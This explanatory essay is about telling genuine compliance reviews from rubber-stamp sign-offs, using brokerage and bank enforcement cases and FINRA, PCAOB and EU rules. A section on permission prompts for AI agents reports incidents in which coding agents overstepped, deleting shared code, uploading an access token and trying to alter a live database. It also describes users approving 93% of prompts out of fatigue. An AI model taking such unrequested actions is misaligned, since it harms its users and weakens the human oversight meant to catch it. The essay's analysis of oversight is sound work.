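# Recorded sign-offs and real supervision: how to tell whether a logged review took place

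## What a recorded sign-off is and how it can mislead

A sign-off is a recorded mark showing that a named person reviewed or approved something. It can be a signature, initials on a printed report, a click on a button, or a change of status from "open" to "closed". Financial firms collect many sign-offs because they have a legal duty to monitor their customers and staff for misconduct, and because outside examiners often arrive months or years after the event. By then the examiners cannot observe the monitoring itself, so they rely on the record of it.

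A sign-off can be recorded even when no real review took place. In a real review, the person examines the matter with enough information, time, skill and authority to be able to decide otherwise. A nominal approval, or rubber stamp, is a sign-off that someone gives without a real review. All four conditions are necessary. A clerk who was never taught to read a report may have time to study every line, but he lacks the skill to review it. A junior employee who spots a bad trade but has no power to hold it up lacks the authority, so her initials are only a nominal approval.

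Nominal approval is not necessarily dishonest or wrong. Many unusual transactions have an innocent explanation, so a person who approves everything unread will often be right. Even a careful reviewer will sometimes be wrong. Checking whether a single decision was correct therefore does not show whether anyone reviewed the item properly.

### The life of an alert

A brokerage firm trades securities for its customers and often for itself. Suppose a customer buys a block of a cheap, rarely traded stock and sells it two minutes later at the same price. He may have changed his mind, or this may be a wash sale, a trade made to fake activity in the stock without the shares really changing owners.

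The firm's surveillance software checks trades against a set of rules, and this one triggers an alert, an automatic notice that a transaction, message or action may break a rule and needs a person's attention. Some systems deliver alerts one at a time, while others produce an exception report, usually a daily list of flagged transactions. FinCEN, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering authority, describes such reports, including one for wash sales, in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against the New York broker Canaccord Genuity.

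The first record is therefore the alert, with the account, the trades, the rule and the time. The record should also include the rule's settings, because a trade that falls outside them triggers no alert, so a short log can result from narrow settings as well as from a quiet market. FINRA (2026), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, reported in its June list of disciplinary actions that the Chicago firm Great Point Capital had set some alerts so narrowly that they excluded potentially manipulative trading.

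Next the alert joins a queue. The system typically gives it an arrival time, an owner and a status. The firm's backlog is the set of alerts it has generated but not yet reviewed, and the time between an alert's arrival and its first opening shows how far behind the reviewers are.

Then someone opens it, usually an employee in compliance, the department that checks whether the firm follows the rules. The FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, describes what should happen next. (The FFIEC is the council through which the federal bank regulators agree on common standards; the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.) The manual is written for banks, but brokers have a closely similar duty to report suspicious activity. Under the manual, reviewers should have access to account systems, what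 the firm knows about the customer, and outside sources such as media searches. For the suspected wash sale, the reviewer would want to know who was on the other side of both trades. If the firm's systems keep an audit trail, an automatic record of who did what and when, it will include each look-up, but a phone call to the trader may leave no record unless somebody writes it down.

If the reviewer is satisfied, she closes the alert. The system records her name, the time and the new status. If the firm asks for a closing note, she also gives her reason, either in her own words or from a menu. The firm's written procedures should specify what she needs to check and when to pass the matter on. FINRA found that Great Point's procedures did neither, and that they did not provide for a supervisor to review the alerts compliance staff had closed.

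If she is not satisfied, she escalates the alert to a more senior person or a specialist for investigation. An authorized person or committee then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), which a US financial firm must send to the Treasury when it suspects crime. Brokers must report suspicious transactions that total at least $5,000, generally within 30 calendar days of first detecting the relevant facts. FFIEC explains that this period begins once the firm has carried out an appropriate review and judged the trade suspicious, not when the software flags it. An alert that nobody opens therefore does not by itself start the 30 days, although examiners expect firms to finish their reviews within a reasonable time.

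A bank that files a suspicious activity report must keep the report and its supporting documents for five years. NCUA (2025), the regulator of US credit unions, states in joint guidance with other agencies that the Bank Secrecy Act carries no requirement or expectation to document a decision not to file. The examiners' manual still advises banks to record their reasons either way, though a notice above that text refers examiners to the newer guidance. Decisions not to file, which an outsider would most like to check, can therefore have the least documentation.

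### Who brings the cases, and how far to trust the documents

Much of the public evidence about empty or false sign-offs comes from enforcement cases. In the US securities business, three bodies matter most. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a non-governmental, self-regulatory organisation that writes rules for its member firms, examines them and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the primary federal regulator of brokers, and FINRA examines brokers under authority the SEC has delegated to it. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act and can impose civil penalties for wilful violations.

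FinCEN's and FINRA's work overlaps. For instance, FinCEN's order against Canaccord draws on several FINRA examinations, so orders from both about the same conduct would not be two independent confirmations.

The weight of the documents these bodies publish also depends on how the case ended. In a contested case, the firm disputes the charges, both sides present evidence, and a judge or hearing panel issues a decision stating which facts the evidence proved. By then, the losing side has had a chance to challenge the witnesses and records.

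Many cases end earlier, in a settlement. FINRA's usual form is a Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent, in which the firm accepts a penalty and lets FINRA enter its findings "without admitting or denying" them. That phrase appears in many of the cases in FINRA's June list. Eckert and Paredes (2026), in *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*, an outside review that FINRA commissioned, caution that settlements are negotiated and "not tantamount to opinions rendered by independent third-party arbiters". They also recommend that the letters give more context, including mitigating facts. A settlement letter may therefore leave out facts that counted in the firm's favour.

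The SEC settles on similar terms, but from 1972 it also refused to settle a case involving a sanction unless the other side promised not to deny the allegations in public. The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) ended that policy in May, and the agency will not enforce the old promises either. Because firms that settled under the policy were bound by that promise, their silence afterward is no sign that they agreed with the allegations. The SEC also acknowledges that when it settles, it gives up the chance to obtain findings of fact and conclusions of law.

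Settled findings are still decent evidence of the broad facts, because they set out what a regulator was prepared to try to prove after an investigation, and the firm chose to pay a penalty without contesting them. They are weaker evidence of the details, especially what individual employees knew or intended.

A consent order with admissions is stronger because the firm accepts the facts as true, though the parties still negotiate it. In 2026, Canaccord admitted both the statement of facts and the violations in FinCEN's order. The scope of such an admission still needs close reading. Canaccord admitted wilfulness only in the sense used in civil enforcement of the Bank Secrecy Act. FinCEN notes that reckless disregard or wilful blindness is enough to meet that standard, so the firm did not admit to knowing it was breaking the law.

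### Five things that may lie behind a log entry

An examiner reading a firm's review log may be looking at any of five situations besides the ordinary one, in which someone did the work and recorded it. In the table, the bulk closure and the phone call are invented examples, and the others come from enforcement cases.

| What happened | What the log shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed the item | An open alert, or a report with no mark on it | Canaccord left several kinds of trading report unread for stretches of months to four years, FinCEN found |
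| Someone closed the item without reviewing it | An ordinary closure | A supervisor selects 300 waiting alerts and sets them all to "closed" with one command |
| Someone reviewed the item too thinly to matter | An ordinary closure | Great Point's supervisors marked all of a salesman's misleading emails "compliant", FINRA found |
| Someone made up the record later | An ordinary closure, perhaps with a false date | A Canaccord employee falsified nearly 400 documents when FINRA asked about the firm's reviews, according to FinCEN |
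| Someone carried out a real review and left no record | An open alert, or a report with no mark on it | A reviewer checks the trade, rings the trader, is satisfied and writes nothing down |

Neither a sign-off nor its absence proves whether a review took place. A report may be unmarked because the reviewer neglected it, or because a conscientious reviewer hates paperwork and didn't record the review. A marked report may have had a real review, a careless one, or none at all, and the mark itself may be forged. An examiner who treats every blank as proof of neglect and every mark as proof of work will wrong some careful reviewers and accept forged sign-offs.

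The right response depends on which of these happened. Unread reports suggest too few staff or too many alerts, while superficial reviews suggest poor training or instructions. Fabricating a review is dishonest, and Canaccord dismissed the two employees involved. A real review without a record is at worst a record-keeping failure, and if the reviewer decided not to file a suspicious activity report, the missing record may not breach the Bank Secrecy Act.

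A sign-off does not always show whether the reviewer read the material. The Great Point salesman sent retail customers more than a thousand emails about private placements, which are sales of securities outside the public market. The emails contained misleading or exaggerated statements, and dozens falsely called him an investment banker. His supervisors may have read them and seen nothing wrong, or they may have clicked "compliant" without reading them. Either would leave the same record, so telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as the time between clicks.

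Regulators' wording also doesn't always make clear whether a review took place. In another settled case, FINRA found that J.P. Morgan Securities "failed to reasonably act upon thousands of supervisory alerts" concerning one representative's customers. That phrase would cover both alerts that nobody opened and alerts that somebody opened but dismissed without proper review. The firm has since paid more than $55 million to customers who complained about how the representative handled their accounts.

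Even the name in the log can be wrong. At MCAP, a New York firm, a supervisor used a colleague's user ID and password to send forms to FINRA. The colleague appeared responsible for more than 75 forms but, according to FINRA, had handled none of them.

A sign-off mark alone is weak evidence of a review. It supports the claim that a review took place only to the extent that it would be less likely to appear without one. If the software will not release an item from the queue until someone clicks, the click appears whether or not anyone reviewed the item. Clicking takes a second, and someone who skipped the review has as much reason to click as someone who did it, and probably more if an examiner is coming.

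### Permission prompts

The same problem affects people who supervise AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, by default asks for its user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. These requests, called permission prompts, exist because agents sometimes overstep. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from Anthropic's internal log in which an agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter the structure of a live database. But the prompts come often, users accept 93% of them, and Anthropic describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

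A brokerage reviewer usually looks at a trade that has already happened, while the user of an agent decides before the action, when a refusal can still prevent the harm. A real review therefore does more good there, and a nominal one does more harm. A log entry reading "approved" proves only that an approval reached the system. It doesn't prove that the user read the command, understood what it would do and might have refused it, just as a supervisor's initials on a trading report don't prove that the supervisor reviewed the trades.

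For a sign-off to count as evidence of a real review, the log must also contain something that would probably look different if nobody had read the item, such as the files the reviewer opened before deciding or a known bad case that she caught.

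## What rules and courts require of a real review

An examiner needs to know how much review the law requires before judging a sign-off. Brokerage regulators and auditors ask whether a firm's reviews would catch misconduct or errors. European data-protection law has a narrower test, which is whether a person had any real say in a decision that a computer prepared.

### The brokerage rule

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* (Rule 3110) is the main supervision rule for US brokers. It took effect on 1 December 2014, according to FINRA's *Consolidated Supervision Rules*. Each firm must run a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The test applies to the system, so one bad trade that gets past a sound system doesn't by itself put the firm in breach. The firm must also "establish, maintain, and enforce" written procedures, so it breaks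 the rule if nobody follows its manual, however good the manual is.

Registered principals, the managers registered with FINRA to supervise others, do most of the reviewing. The firm must give them the authority to do the job and make reasonable efforts to confirm that they are qualified by experience or training. Supervisors may not supervise themselves, report to the people they supervise, or depend on those people for their pay or continued employment. A manager who reads every trade may still not be free to object if the trader sets the manager's bonus. The rule allows exceptions where a firm is too small or a supervisor too senior to comply, but the firm must document its reasons. An examiner should therefore read the log alongside a chart of who reports to whom.

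For emails and other messages, the rule requires a record that clearly identifies the reviewer, the message, the date of review, and what the firm did about any significant regulatory issue found in the review. It also states that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review."

The required record cannot prove that a review met the standard in that last sentence. If a message raises no issue, the record consists of a name, an item and a date, which a reviewer can enter with a click whether or not they read the message carefully. The rule does not require the time of day, the length of the review or a reason for finding the message acceptable. A firm can therefore have complete paperwork and still have broken the rule, and an examiner who checks only that every field is filled in has not tested whether the firm met the requirement about opening messages.

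Under the same rule, FINRA asks for more evidence of attention from an employee watching a training webcast than from the supervisor reading that employee's email. Firms must hold a compliance meeting with their registered staff at least once a year, and they may use an on-demand webcast. If they do, FINRA's example calls for a unique login, software that tracks the time each person spends on the webcast, confirmation clicks along the way and a statement of completion at the end.

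The evidence requirement is looser for trades than for messages. A registered principal must review all transactions in the firm's securities business, and the review must be "evidenced in writing", but the rule doesn't list what the writing must contain. Firms may also use a risk-based review system. They then don't have to examine each transaction in detail, as long as the system gives them enough information to focus on the areas with the most violations and the greatest risk.

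Firms must also check trades in their own accounts, and in the accounts of staff and certain relatives, for possible insider trading and manipulation, and must promptly investigate any suspect trade. Those with an investment banking business must send FINRA a quarterly report, signed by a senior officer, giving the start date, status and outcome of each investigation. An examiner can compare this report with the alert log. If the log shows a dozen of these trades escalated for investigation in the spring and the quarterly report lists none, somebody needs to explain the difference.

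A principal may delegate parts of message review to people who are not registered, but he remains ultimately responsible and must take reasonable steps to see that they do the work properly. His sign-off may then mean only that he checked on the people who read the messages. That can be legitimate supervision, but the examiner has to test it by asking what he did to check on them.

FINRA is revising some of its supervision rules. Its October 2026 policy agenda lists planned changes to the rules on branch offices and remote inspections, as well as a broader effort to modernise supervision, on which it is still gathering opinions.

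### The auditors' test

Auditors face the same problem when a company says that a manager checks the figures every month. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its staff wrote in *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) that verifying a sign-off "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness", where a control is any procedure meant to prevent or catch errors in the accounts. The alert gives the staff's view and is not binding, but it explains how to apply auditing standards that are.

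The staff wrote it because PCAOB inspectors had found that in 46 of 309 inspected audits (15%), the audit firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls. One failing they often cited was inadequate testing of managers' reviews.

The alert divides the test into two parts. First, the auditor asks whether the review could work if people carried it out as described. That depends on the information the reviewer uses, the steps she takes, how often she does the review, whether she has the necessary competence and authority, and how precise the review is. For example, a manager who compares total revenue with last year's total will miss an error that a comparison by product line would reveal. Similarly, a trading supervisor who sees only each customer's daily totals cannot spot a purchase and sale made two minutes apart.

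Second, the auditor tests whether the review worked in practice. He selects some past reviews and gathers evidence of the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate significant differences, and the conclusions she reached. He also checks that someone corrected any errors that needed it.

The staff's worked example is a company with four branches. Each month, the controller who keeps a branch's accounts compares the branch's expenses with the previous year's and with the forecast. She investigates any difference above a set threshold and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. To test this review, the auditor obtains the figures she used, repeats the analysis, and compares his list of significant differences with hers. He may sit in on some of the meetings or read summaries of them, and he inspects what the chief financial officer was given. If the figures came from a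 computer system, he must also test whether they were complete and accurate, since a diligent review of a faulty report can miss the error.

An examiner could treat closed alerts in much the same way. He would pick a sample, get the information available to the reviewer at the time, and work through each alert before looking at her decision. If he would have escalated several that she closed, the sign-offs look weak.

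Agreement is less informative, since someone who closes mostly harmless alerts without reading them will usually be right too. The auditor therefore also wants evidence of the steps the reviewer took. According to the alert, an auditor cannot infer that a control works merely because he found no errors in the accounts, but he should count any error the control missed as evidence against it.

The auditors' test is more demanding than the record-keeping part of Rule 3110, and more useful for telling a real review from a nominal one. But auditors look for errors large enough to matter to a company's accounts, and a manipulative trade may be far smaller. An examiner who borrows the method therefore has to set a lower threshold.

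### European law on token involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Because the article doesn't apply when a person takes part in the decision, companies have a reason to add a sign-off even if that person contributes nothing.

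Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities revised in 2018, human oversight must be meaningful and more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the computer's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated. The authorities also advise companies to record how much a human takes part and at what stage.

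The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 in April 2023, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some of the Uber drivers had lost access to their accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed these cases, but the court was not persuaded that their part had been much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. A court may therefore want to know who the reviewers were and what they were able to judge, and a review log that lists only names and dates doesn't show that.

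The UK has since put the idea into statute in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act gives little guidance on what "meaningful" requires, but people applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's characteristics or behaviour.

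Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and credit scoring, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

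For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the Act requires the log to identify them. The second check helps only if that person looks independently, and the log does not show whether they did. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, so there is no enforcement record yet.

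### Guidance on supervising AI agents

Rule 3110 applies to a firm's use of AI agents, even though software is not one of the "associated persons" the firm must supervise. The firm's written procedures must cover its types of business as well as its people, and its duty to review transactions extends to all of them, including trades placed by an agent.

FINRA has so far made suggestions about AI agents without adding new requirements. It discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in its December 2025 annual oversight report, according to a law firm's summary, Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI* page lists matters firms may wish to consider, including where to have a "human in the loop" and how to track an agent's actions and decisions. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* described strong logging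 and audit capabilities as an emerging baseline expectation, even without formal rule changes. FINRA held a roundtable in September 2026 and was still gathering views for guidance on AI tools in October.

The next annual report, which FINRA published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. In it, FINRA suggests that firms give agents narrow access to their systems and no access to those that trade, make payments or alter accounts, keep detailed activity logs, and establish clear authority to shut an agent down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warns that agents working with "minimal or no human validation" create risks that limited auditability may make worse.

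An activity log would help with that, though it records what the agent did and leaves out what the approver looked at first.

International guidance has moved in a similar direction. The Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for the world's financial regulators, published final guidance on AI in October 2026. The board wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and to oversee agents more intensively where the risk is higher, according to a Reuters report carried in The Express Tribune as *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A badly chosen trigger can send the approver more requests than she can read.

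The board also dropped a draft recommendation that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". It said agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. A supervisor who has worked with a trader for years can often guess what he meant by an odd order. That guess is less reliable with an agent, so she has more reason to check the details of the action itself before approving it.

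### Comparing the standards

| Standard | Information | Time | Competence | Authority | Written reason | What a log can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Enough to direct a risk-based review of trades | Only as a factor when one principal covers several offices | Yes | Yes | No, but for messages a record of action on significant issues | Reviewer, item and date |
| PCAOB staff alert | Yes, and the auditor tests its accuracy | No, though the review must happen often enough | Yes | Yes | No set form, but the auditor needs evidence of steps and conclusions | Frequency, and steps if the system records them |
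| GDPR Article 22 guidelines | Yes, all relevant data | No | Yes | Yes | No, but they advise recording the human's part | How often people change the computer's result |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Yes, enough to interpret the output | No | Yes | Yes | No | Reversals and stops |

All four standards require competence and authority, the qualities a log shows least well. Training records, job descriptions and reporting lines provide evidence of them. A history of refusals that the firm respected is stronger evidence, because it shows the reviewer using that authority.

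A log can easily measure how long a review took, but none of the four sets a minimum time for an individual review. Time still matters under all of them, because someone who spends three seconds on a ten-page file cannot have considered all the relevant data or investigated a significant difference. A very short review time is evidence that the reviewer failed to meet some other requirement, though it is not usually a violation in itself.

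### Whether the words are too vague to test

Schwab (2026), in *4 questions to help advisors avoid AI tools with risky embedded flaws*, calls "human in the loop" an increasingly vague catchphrase that AI providers use as a "verbal safety net". "Reasonable" and "meaningful" are arguably just as vague. Two firms can interpret these words differently in good faith and not learn which was right until an examiner arrives, when it is already known which trades turned out badly. If a fixed rule required reviewers to spend two minutes on every alert and write down a reason, they would know in advance what they had to do, and anyone could check from the log whether they had done it.

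A fixed rule would require the same effort for a harmless duplicate as for a likely wash sale. It would also be easy to satisfy without a review, since a reviewer could open the alert and close it two minutes later without reading it. A looser standard lets reviewers spend more effort on riskier alerts. Rule 3110 requires firms to consider their size, the volume and complexity of their business, their employees' disciplinary history and any warning signs. The PCAOB staff likewise want more testing of controls that carry more risk.

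FINRA is moving further toward looser standards. freewritings.law's *FINRA proposes amendments to Rule 2210* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal to use risk-based supervision instead of requiring a principal to approve certain communications with retail customers before use. The same month, FINRA proposed to stop requiring a principal's approval of late allocations of bulk orders from investment advisers, citing the approval's "limited utility" in an automated environment. That change took effect in November. Removing a sign-off that protects nobody is sensible and leaves principals more time for the reviews that matter.

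The objection is weaker against Rule 3110 than it first appears, because the rule requires each firm to write down its own procedures. Suppose a firm's procedures require anyone reviewing a wash-sale alert to find out who was on the other side of both trades. Whether the reviewer did so is then a question of fact, and an audit trail may show it. Whether the procedures were adequate for the risk is still open to argument, but the Great Point case showed that a firm cannot avoid the rule by writing minimal procedures.

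The UK Act's definition does not itself specify what counts as "meaningful human involvement", so the objection has more force there. A company can reduce the uncertainty by deciding beforehand what its reviewers must look at and when they may overrule the computer, and by keeping evidence that they followed those rules.

Risk-based review makes gaps in a log harder to interpret. If a firm chose to review one low-risk trade in twenty, the other nineteen will have no sign-off, and that may be lawful. The examiner therefore needs the sampling plan, the reasons for it and the date the firm adopted it. If the firm wrote the plan after the examiner's first letter, the plan may just be an excuse for failing to review trades.

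## Backlogs, bulk closures and workloads no reviewer could meet

Once an examiner knows which alerts a firm had to review, she can count how many it did review and check whether its staff had enough hours for the work. She needs only a few totals, and before she opens any files, these can sometimes show that a set of sign-offs cannot be genuine.

### Making the totals agree

Over any period, the alerts waiting at the start plus the new ones should equal the total closed, escalated and still waiting at the end. Suppose a firm begins March with 1,200 unreviewed alerts and its software generates 5,000 more. Staff close 4,300 and escalate 100, so the backlog at the end of the month should be 1,800. If the queue holds only 900, the other 900 have disappeared without a recorded decision.

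The discrepancy may have a harmless cause. Some systems merge several alerts about one customer into a single case, which makes the queue look shorter. If staff reopen an alert and close it again, it may be counted twice, which makes the total too high. In either case, the firm should be able to list the alerts concerned. The examiner should get the number of alerts generated directly from the surveillance software, because the review team's queue won't include alerts that never reached it.

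Opened alerts need to be counted separately from closed ones, because some systems let a user close an alert from a list without opening it. If staff closed 4,300 alerts but opened only 2,600 different ones, they closed at least 1,700 without opening them.

The next step is to group the closures by day and by person. A reviewer with 2,000 closures in a month averages about 100 per working day, which is heavy but may be possible. If she made 1,900 of them on the last Friday, she had about 15 seconds for each, assuming she worked eight hours without a break.

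Such a spike can also be innocent. A faulty price feed might set off 1,900 identical alerts, and a supervisor who has reviewed the feed and confirmed the fault can reasonably close them together. The firm should then have a record of the fault and of how the supervisor confirmed it. Or the reviewer may have worked through the alerts all week and entered her decisions on Friday, in which case the system should show that she opened them on the earlier days.

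### Velocity Clearing

Counting the alerts would have exposed most of what FINRA found at Velocity Clearing, a US broker that settled with it in September 2025. According to FX News Group's *Velocity Clearing to pay $1M fine for alleged non-compliance*, the firm's surveillance system generated nearly 150,000 alerts about possible manipulation by customers between December 2019 and June 2023. More than 100,000 of them concerned cross trades, in which a broker matches one customer's buy order with another's sell order, and spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders he intends to cancel. Velocity closed more than 147,000 of the alerts, or 98%, without investigating them.

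Staff closed about a third of the alerts on the day they arose, but this alone proves little because a prompt and careful team would also close many that quickly. The daily totals are much stronger evidence. Compliance staff often closed hundreds or thousands of alerts in one day, and someone who closes 1,000 in eight hours has less than 29 seconds for each. No supervisor checked the alerts after closure.

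For part of the period, one employee with substantial other duties handled all the alerts. Velocity later hired five more compliance staff, but gave them no written guidance or training on how to review an alert. Its procedures didn't specify what to consider, whether a customer's earlier alerts mattered, or when to involve a principal.

The firm also didn't turn on the software's check for prearranged trading, in which the two sides of a trade agree on it privately beforehand, until December 2022. By then, other brokers had asked Velocity about possible prearranged trading by more than 40 of its customers. Once the check was on, it produced more than 10,000 alerts in about three months, and nobody reviewed any of them.

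In July 2023 Velocity replaced the system, and the new one generated about 15.2 million alerts. FINRA found that the firm closed "nearly all" of these without investigation or action, but also that more than 5.2 million remained unreviewed in early 2025. These findings are hard to reconcile, because if 5.2 million alerts were still open, Velocity had closed at most 10 million, or about two thirds. Perhaps "nearly all" covers only the alerts the firm had dealt with, or perhaps the firm closed the rest before it settled. Either way, millions of alerts received no real review.

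Velocity accepted a censure and a $1 million fine, most of which goes to a dozen stock exchanges, and agreed to hire an independent consultant. Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* concludes that trade monitoring fails when a firm generates and closes alerts without review or follow-up. The new system made this failure about a hundred times larger because it produced more alerts while no one had more time to read them.

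### How many reviewers the work would take

The number of reviewers a firm needs equals the number of alerts arriving each day times the minutes each one takes to review, divided by the minutes one person works in a day.

If the 15.2 million alerts from Velocity's new system built up over roughly 400 trading days, from July 2023 to early 2025, they averaged about 38,000 a day. At five minutes each, one person can clear 96 in eight hours, so the firm would have needed about 400 reviewers. The five minutes is an assumption, but even at one minute each, Velocity would have needed about 80. If the alerts instead built up over the whole period until the settlement, about 560 trading days, the firm would have needed about 280 reviewers at five minutes each.

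The old system, by contrast, produced nearly 150,000 alerts over some 900 trading days, or about 167 a day, which two full-time reviewers could handle at five minutes each. FINRA still found the staffing inadequate, and it may well have been, since the alerts may have come in bursts, the five extra staff may have arrived late, and a suspicious pattern of trades can take hours to investigate. But the workload was not plainly impossible, so it cannot fully explain why the firm investigated almost nothing.

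Money Laundering Watch's *FinCEN Assesses Civil Penalty Against CommunityBank of Texas for AML Program Weaknesses* (2021) describes a similar workload at the bank, where three analysts each had to review an average of 100 alerts a day. (AML stands for anti-money-laundering.) An eight-hour day without breaks would leave 4.8 minutes for each alert, or 3.6 minutes if meetings and lunch cut the day to six working hours.

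| Workload | Alerts a day | Reviewers | Time for each alert in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity, old system, one employee | About 167 | 1 | 2.9 minutes |
| Velocity, old system, after hiring | About 167 | 6 | 17 minutes |
| Velocity, new system, if it had the same six staff | About 38,000 | 6 | 4.5 seconds |
| CommunityBank of Texas | About 300 | 3 | 4.8 minutes |

The table is generous to the firms because it assumes that everyone worked on alerts full time. Velocity's lone reviewer did not.

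Nearly five minutes may be enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but it would not have been enough for one CommunityBank customer, a used-car dealer whose accounts set off alerts on hundreds of transactions. The alerts pointed to money laundering or structuring (splitting up cash transactions to avoid a reporting threshold). Staff closed some of the investigations after accepting implausible explanations from the bank's own relationship manager and credit officers. The customer later pleaded guilty to structuring, tax evasion and money laundering connected with an illegal sports-betting business. FinCEN found in its consent order, in which the bank admitted major shortcomings, that analysts reviewed supporting documents inadequately because of the volume of alerts.

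A capacity calculation can prove that staff did not review everything, but not that they did. It can also overstate the work. Ten alerts about one trader on one morning may need only one investigation, so the examiner should ask how many separate situations the alerts covered. She also needs the hours staff spent on alerts, which she can get from rotas and job descriptions, because a chart showing six people in compliance doesn't mean that all six were reviewing alerts.

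### Backlogs, and what happens when firms rush to clear them

A firm that can't keep up with its alerts, and doesn't close them unread, will build up a backlog. USAA Federal Savings Bank had about 90,000 unreviewed alerts when FinCEN penalised it in 2022. The bank paid a total of $140 million to FinCEN and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of national banks. FinCEN said the bank had received "ample notice and opportunity" to fix its programme. Compliance Cohort's *OCC Issues Cease and Desist Order Against USAA Federal Savings Bank* reports that the OCC issued a new order in December 2024, again citing significant violations of the bank's duty to report suspicious activity.

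Regulators blamed chronic understaffing for a large backlog and late suspicious activity reports at Shinhan Bank America, according to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*. When it announced a $15 million penalty in 2023, FinCEN said the bank had known of its deficiencies since as early as 2015. The alerts may also have been poor. Money Laundering Watch's *FinCEN Issues a 15 Million Dollar Civil Penalty Against Shinhan Bank America* (2023) notes that the bank did not consistently check the information customers gave it about themselves and pass it to the monitoring system. Extra reviewers would have helped less because the system was comparing transactions with incomplete customer information.

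To judge the size of a backlog, the examiner has to divide it by the number of alerts the team can properly review in a day. If no new alerts arrive, a backlog of 90,000 is less than four weeks' work for 50 reviewers who each clear 96 alerts a day, but more than a year's work for three. The age of the oldest alerts also matters, because a suspicious customer can keep moving money while the alert waits.

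Fast growth is a common cause of backlogs. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) fined Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, $40 million in April 2025. Block's backlog had grown from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 in 2020. According to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023) against the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the exchange handled 25 times as many transactions in November 2021 as in January 2020. By the end of 2021 it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old, and more than 14,000 customers waiting for the deeper background checks that riskier customers require.

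Coinbase then hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to "burn through" the backlog of alerts, as JD Supra, a legal news service, quotes from the order. It did not make sure they attended the required training, and it supervised them poorly. An audit firm later examined a batch of about 73,000 alerts that three contractors had cleared, and more than half failed the quality check. For one contractor, 96% of the sampled alerts failed. The three were presumably companies, because three people each clearing 96 alerts a day would have needed about a year.

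These contractors had enough time, at least on paper. With 1,000 people sharing 100,000 alerts, each person had about 100 to review, which is roughly a day's work at five minutes per alert and less than three weeks' work at an hour per alert. But many of them didn't know how to judge an alert, and nobody found this out until they had closed tens of thousands. If the failure rate held across the batch, Coinbase had to redo more than 36,000 reviews.

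The audit firm reported its results in July 2022, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, and Coinbase told NYDFS about the problem only that month, although it had agreed in February to report such issues as they arose. In the meantime, anyone tracking the backlog's size would have seen it shrink and might have concluded that Coinbase was solving the problem. Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and promised to spend another $50 million on compliance over two years, Payments Dive reported.

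An examiner who sees a backlog fall sharply should ask who cleared it, what training they had, and whether anyone checked a sample before the firm closed the rest. If a team that had been closing 500 alerts a week closes 20,000 in a fortnight, she should draw her own sample of those closures.

### When a short queue is the worse sign

A high backlog is a visible failure because the alerts are still open. The firm knows that nobody has reviewed them, and a reviewer still can. When staff close alerts unread, the queue looks normal and no longer shows the firm that the work remains undone. After Velocity had closed 98% of the alerts from its first system, its remaining queue would have looked close to normal.

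Firms can also keep the queue short by generating fewer alerts. U.S. Bank capped the number its monitoring software could produce, based on how many its staff could handle. The bank tested some transactions just outside the limits and found that many were suspicious. It then stopped the tests and kept the caps. In 2018 it agreed to pay a total of $613 million to settle with FinCEN, federal prosecutors and other authorities.

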